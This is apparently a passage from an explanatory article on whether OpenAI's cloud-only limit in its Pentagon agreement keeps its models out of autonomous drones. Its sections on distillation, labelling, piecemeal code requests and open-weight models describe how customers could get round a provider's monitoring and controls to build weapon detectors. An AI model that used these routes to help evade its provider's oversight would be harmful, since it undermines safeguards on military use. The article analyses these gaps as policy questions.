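Live instructions depend most on the connection. At 1 megabit per second, a half-megabyte image takes 4 seconds to send, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres in that time. A drone with its own detector can send a 200-byte report in under 2 milliseconds, and a cloud model could reply with the object to follow. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* objects that a drone receiving targeting decisions from a server wouldn't count as edge deployment, even though those decisions could be made without a person.

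Cutting a drone's link to the cloud might not stop an attack that has already begun. Transformer describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can complete its attack alone once a person has selected the target. A drone that received its target from a cloud model could do the same.

The closest public example of live instructions is a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), unnamed people say that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, with no role in targeting or operating the swarm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal. A second-hand summary, MEXC's *OpenAI selected for $100M Pentagon drone swarm competition*, says that OpenAI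 offered only open-source versions of its models. If so, the teams could run the models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor their use or cut it off.

Labelling moves very little data back from the cloud. The 600 stills in the earlier bandwidth example take 300 megabytes to upload. If each shows five vehicles, and a box with its class name takes 20 bytes, the labels total 60 kilobytes, a hundredth of the size of the 6-megabyte detector they help to train. *Learning on the Fly*, described earlier, used this method. The provider can see the photographs but may not be able to tell from them what the detector is for, because the same labelled trucks could train a traffic counter or a weapon.

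Synthetic data helps when real footage is scarce. Developers might use an image model to generate a thousand pictures of fuel trucks under snow and train the detector on them. As with simulated tests, they still have to check the detector on real footage.

Code can be as ambiguous as labels. A program that keeps a moving object in the centre of a camera image is equally useful to a film crew and a weapon's designers. Developers can also ask for the program in pieces, none of which reveals its overall purpose.

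No public account of OpenAI's agreement describes the Pentagon using OpenAI's models for any of these last four routes. The contract clauses OpenAI has published don't address whether the Pentagon may train other models on the outputs.

### Training a small model to imitate a large one

Distillation copies more of a large model's behaviour than labelling does. Suppose a large model classifies a blurred image of a vehicle and assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "fuel truck", 0.25 to "cargo truck" and 0.05 to "bus". A label would keep only "fuel truck". In distillation, the small model trains to reproduce all three probabilities, so it also learns that this vehicle looks more like a cargo truck than a bus.

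If *p*ᵢ is the large model's probability for class *i* and *q*ᵢ is the small model's, training tries to reduce

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

which is zero only when the two models agree. If the small model gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for the same vehicle, the sum is about 0.12. The program adjusts the small model's weights to lower it, then repeats this over thousands of images.

A provider can make distillation less effective by returning only the model's top answer for each image, which leaves the customer with only labels to train on. It can also look for customers who send huge numbers of similar images, though an ordinary labelling project would look much the same.

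The resulting model copies only a narrow part of what the large model can do. A detector with 3 million weights might learn to recognise vehicles nearly as well as a large model, but it won't learn to plan a mission or write a report. OpenAI can therefore correctly say its model never left the cloud, even if a drone carries a detector that learned from it.

### Where federated learning comes in

Federated averaging can't move a frontier model into a drone, because it combines models weight by weight and needs them to have the same structure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, has roughly 120 billion weights, and nearly all of them would have no counterpart in a detector with 3 million. Even two networks of equal size can't be averaged usefully if their layers differ.

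Federated learning can still spread what a detector has learned from a cloud model through labelling or distillation. If just one ground site uses a cloud model to label its training footage, the next release of the shared detector passes on what was learned to every drone, including those of units with no access to the cloud model. The cloud provider sees the labelling requests but none of the training rounds that follow.

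Size alone keeps frontier models off most small drones. At 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes, and sending it over a 1-megabit-per-second link would take more than five days. OpenAI's ban on edge deployment probably matters more for edge nodes, which can be much larger. Armada, which builds rugged portable data centres, already offers gpt-oss-120b on them and plans to add smaller OpenAI models for particular industries, including defence, according to Edge Infrastructure Review. This arrangement is separate from the Pentagon agreement, so it doesn't breach the cloud-only limit, but it means a cloud-only contract with one customer doesn't keep all of OpenAI's models out of the field.

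### What the provider gains by keeping the weights

An enemy who captures a drone can't extract the weights of a model that runs only in the cloud. Cloud hosting also lets the provider change its safety checks for all users at once, without waiting for drones to reconnect. Bloomberg notes that cloud systems are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. OpenAI adds that its security-cleared staff will work with the government, and that it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. OpenAI would have much less control if it handed over a copy of the weights with a usage policy attached.

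The cloud-only limit therefore rules out a weapon that carries its own copy of OpenAI's contracted model and keeps using it after the company withdraws access. The limit gives the company less control over detectors trained with the model's help. A detector that had learned from the model's labels would keep working after access ended, but its developers would need another source of labels when the enemy repainted its vehicles. They might find one quickly, since other suppliers already sell military AI that works without the cloud. One, TurbineOne, announced in *U.S. Army Airborne Forces Employ Edge AI in Current Operations* (2026) that American units in the Middle East were using its software where cloud access was poor.

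Withdrawing access also requires the provider to notice a violation. Transformer cites a source, first quoted by The Verge, who knew about the companies' negotiations with the Pentagon. The source said that classifiers couldn't confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and that OpenAI couldn't use them to block anything the government considered legal. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety checks. The published clauses allow "all lawful purposes" and don't specify whose decision stands if a classifier blocks a request the department considers lawful.

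### Who approves the use of force

OpenAI's red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published contract clause is narrower, barring the system from independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The Decoder points out that Directive 3000.09 asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

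OpenAI says the contract locks in the policies that existed when it was signed, so a later change couldn't loosen the limits. The published text supports this for weapons testing, where it cites the directive's 2023 version by date. But the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which could matter now that the president has ordered a rewrite of the directive.

Where a model runs doesn't determine who makes the decision. The Navy's mine detector runs on the drone, and sailors check what it finds, but a model in a distant data centre could select targets that nobody reviews. The Atlantic's source called a server's location in Virginia "a distinction without much difference" if the model was making battlefield decisions.

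Putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. Someone who has to approve 200 proposed targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* treats generals' excessive trust in their dashboards as a greater danger than killer drones. It is an interview with Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive. OpenAI itself has warned that traditional oversight becomes nearly impossible when small teams must review systems working at machine speed.

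The Pentagon argues that some decisions have to be automated. Emil Michael, its research chief, gave Pirate Wires the example of telling a missile from a decoy and choosing which weapon to fire at the missile. He said Anthropic had been open to this.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that frontier models aren't yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he doesn't oppose such weapons in principle. Running a model in a data centre instead of on the drone wouldn't stop it from making errors such as mistaking a bus for a tank.
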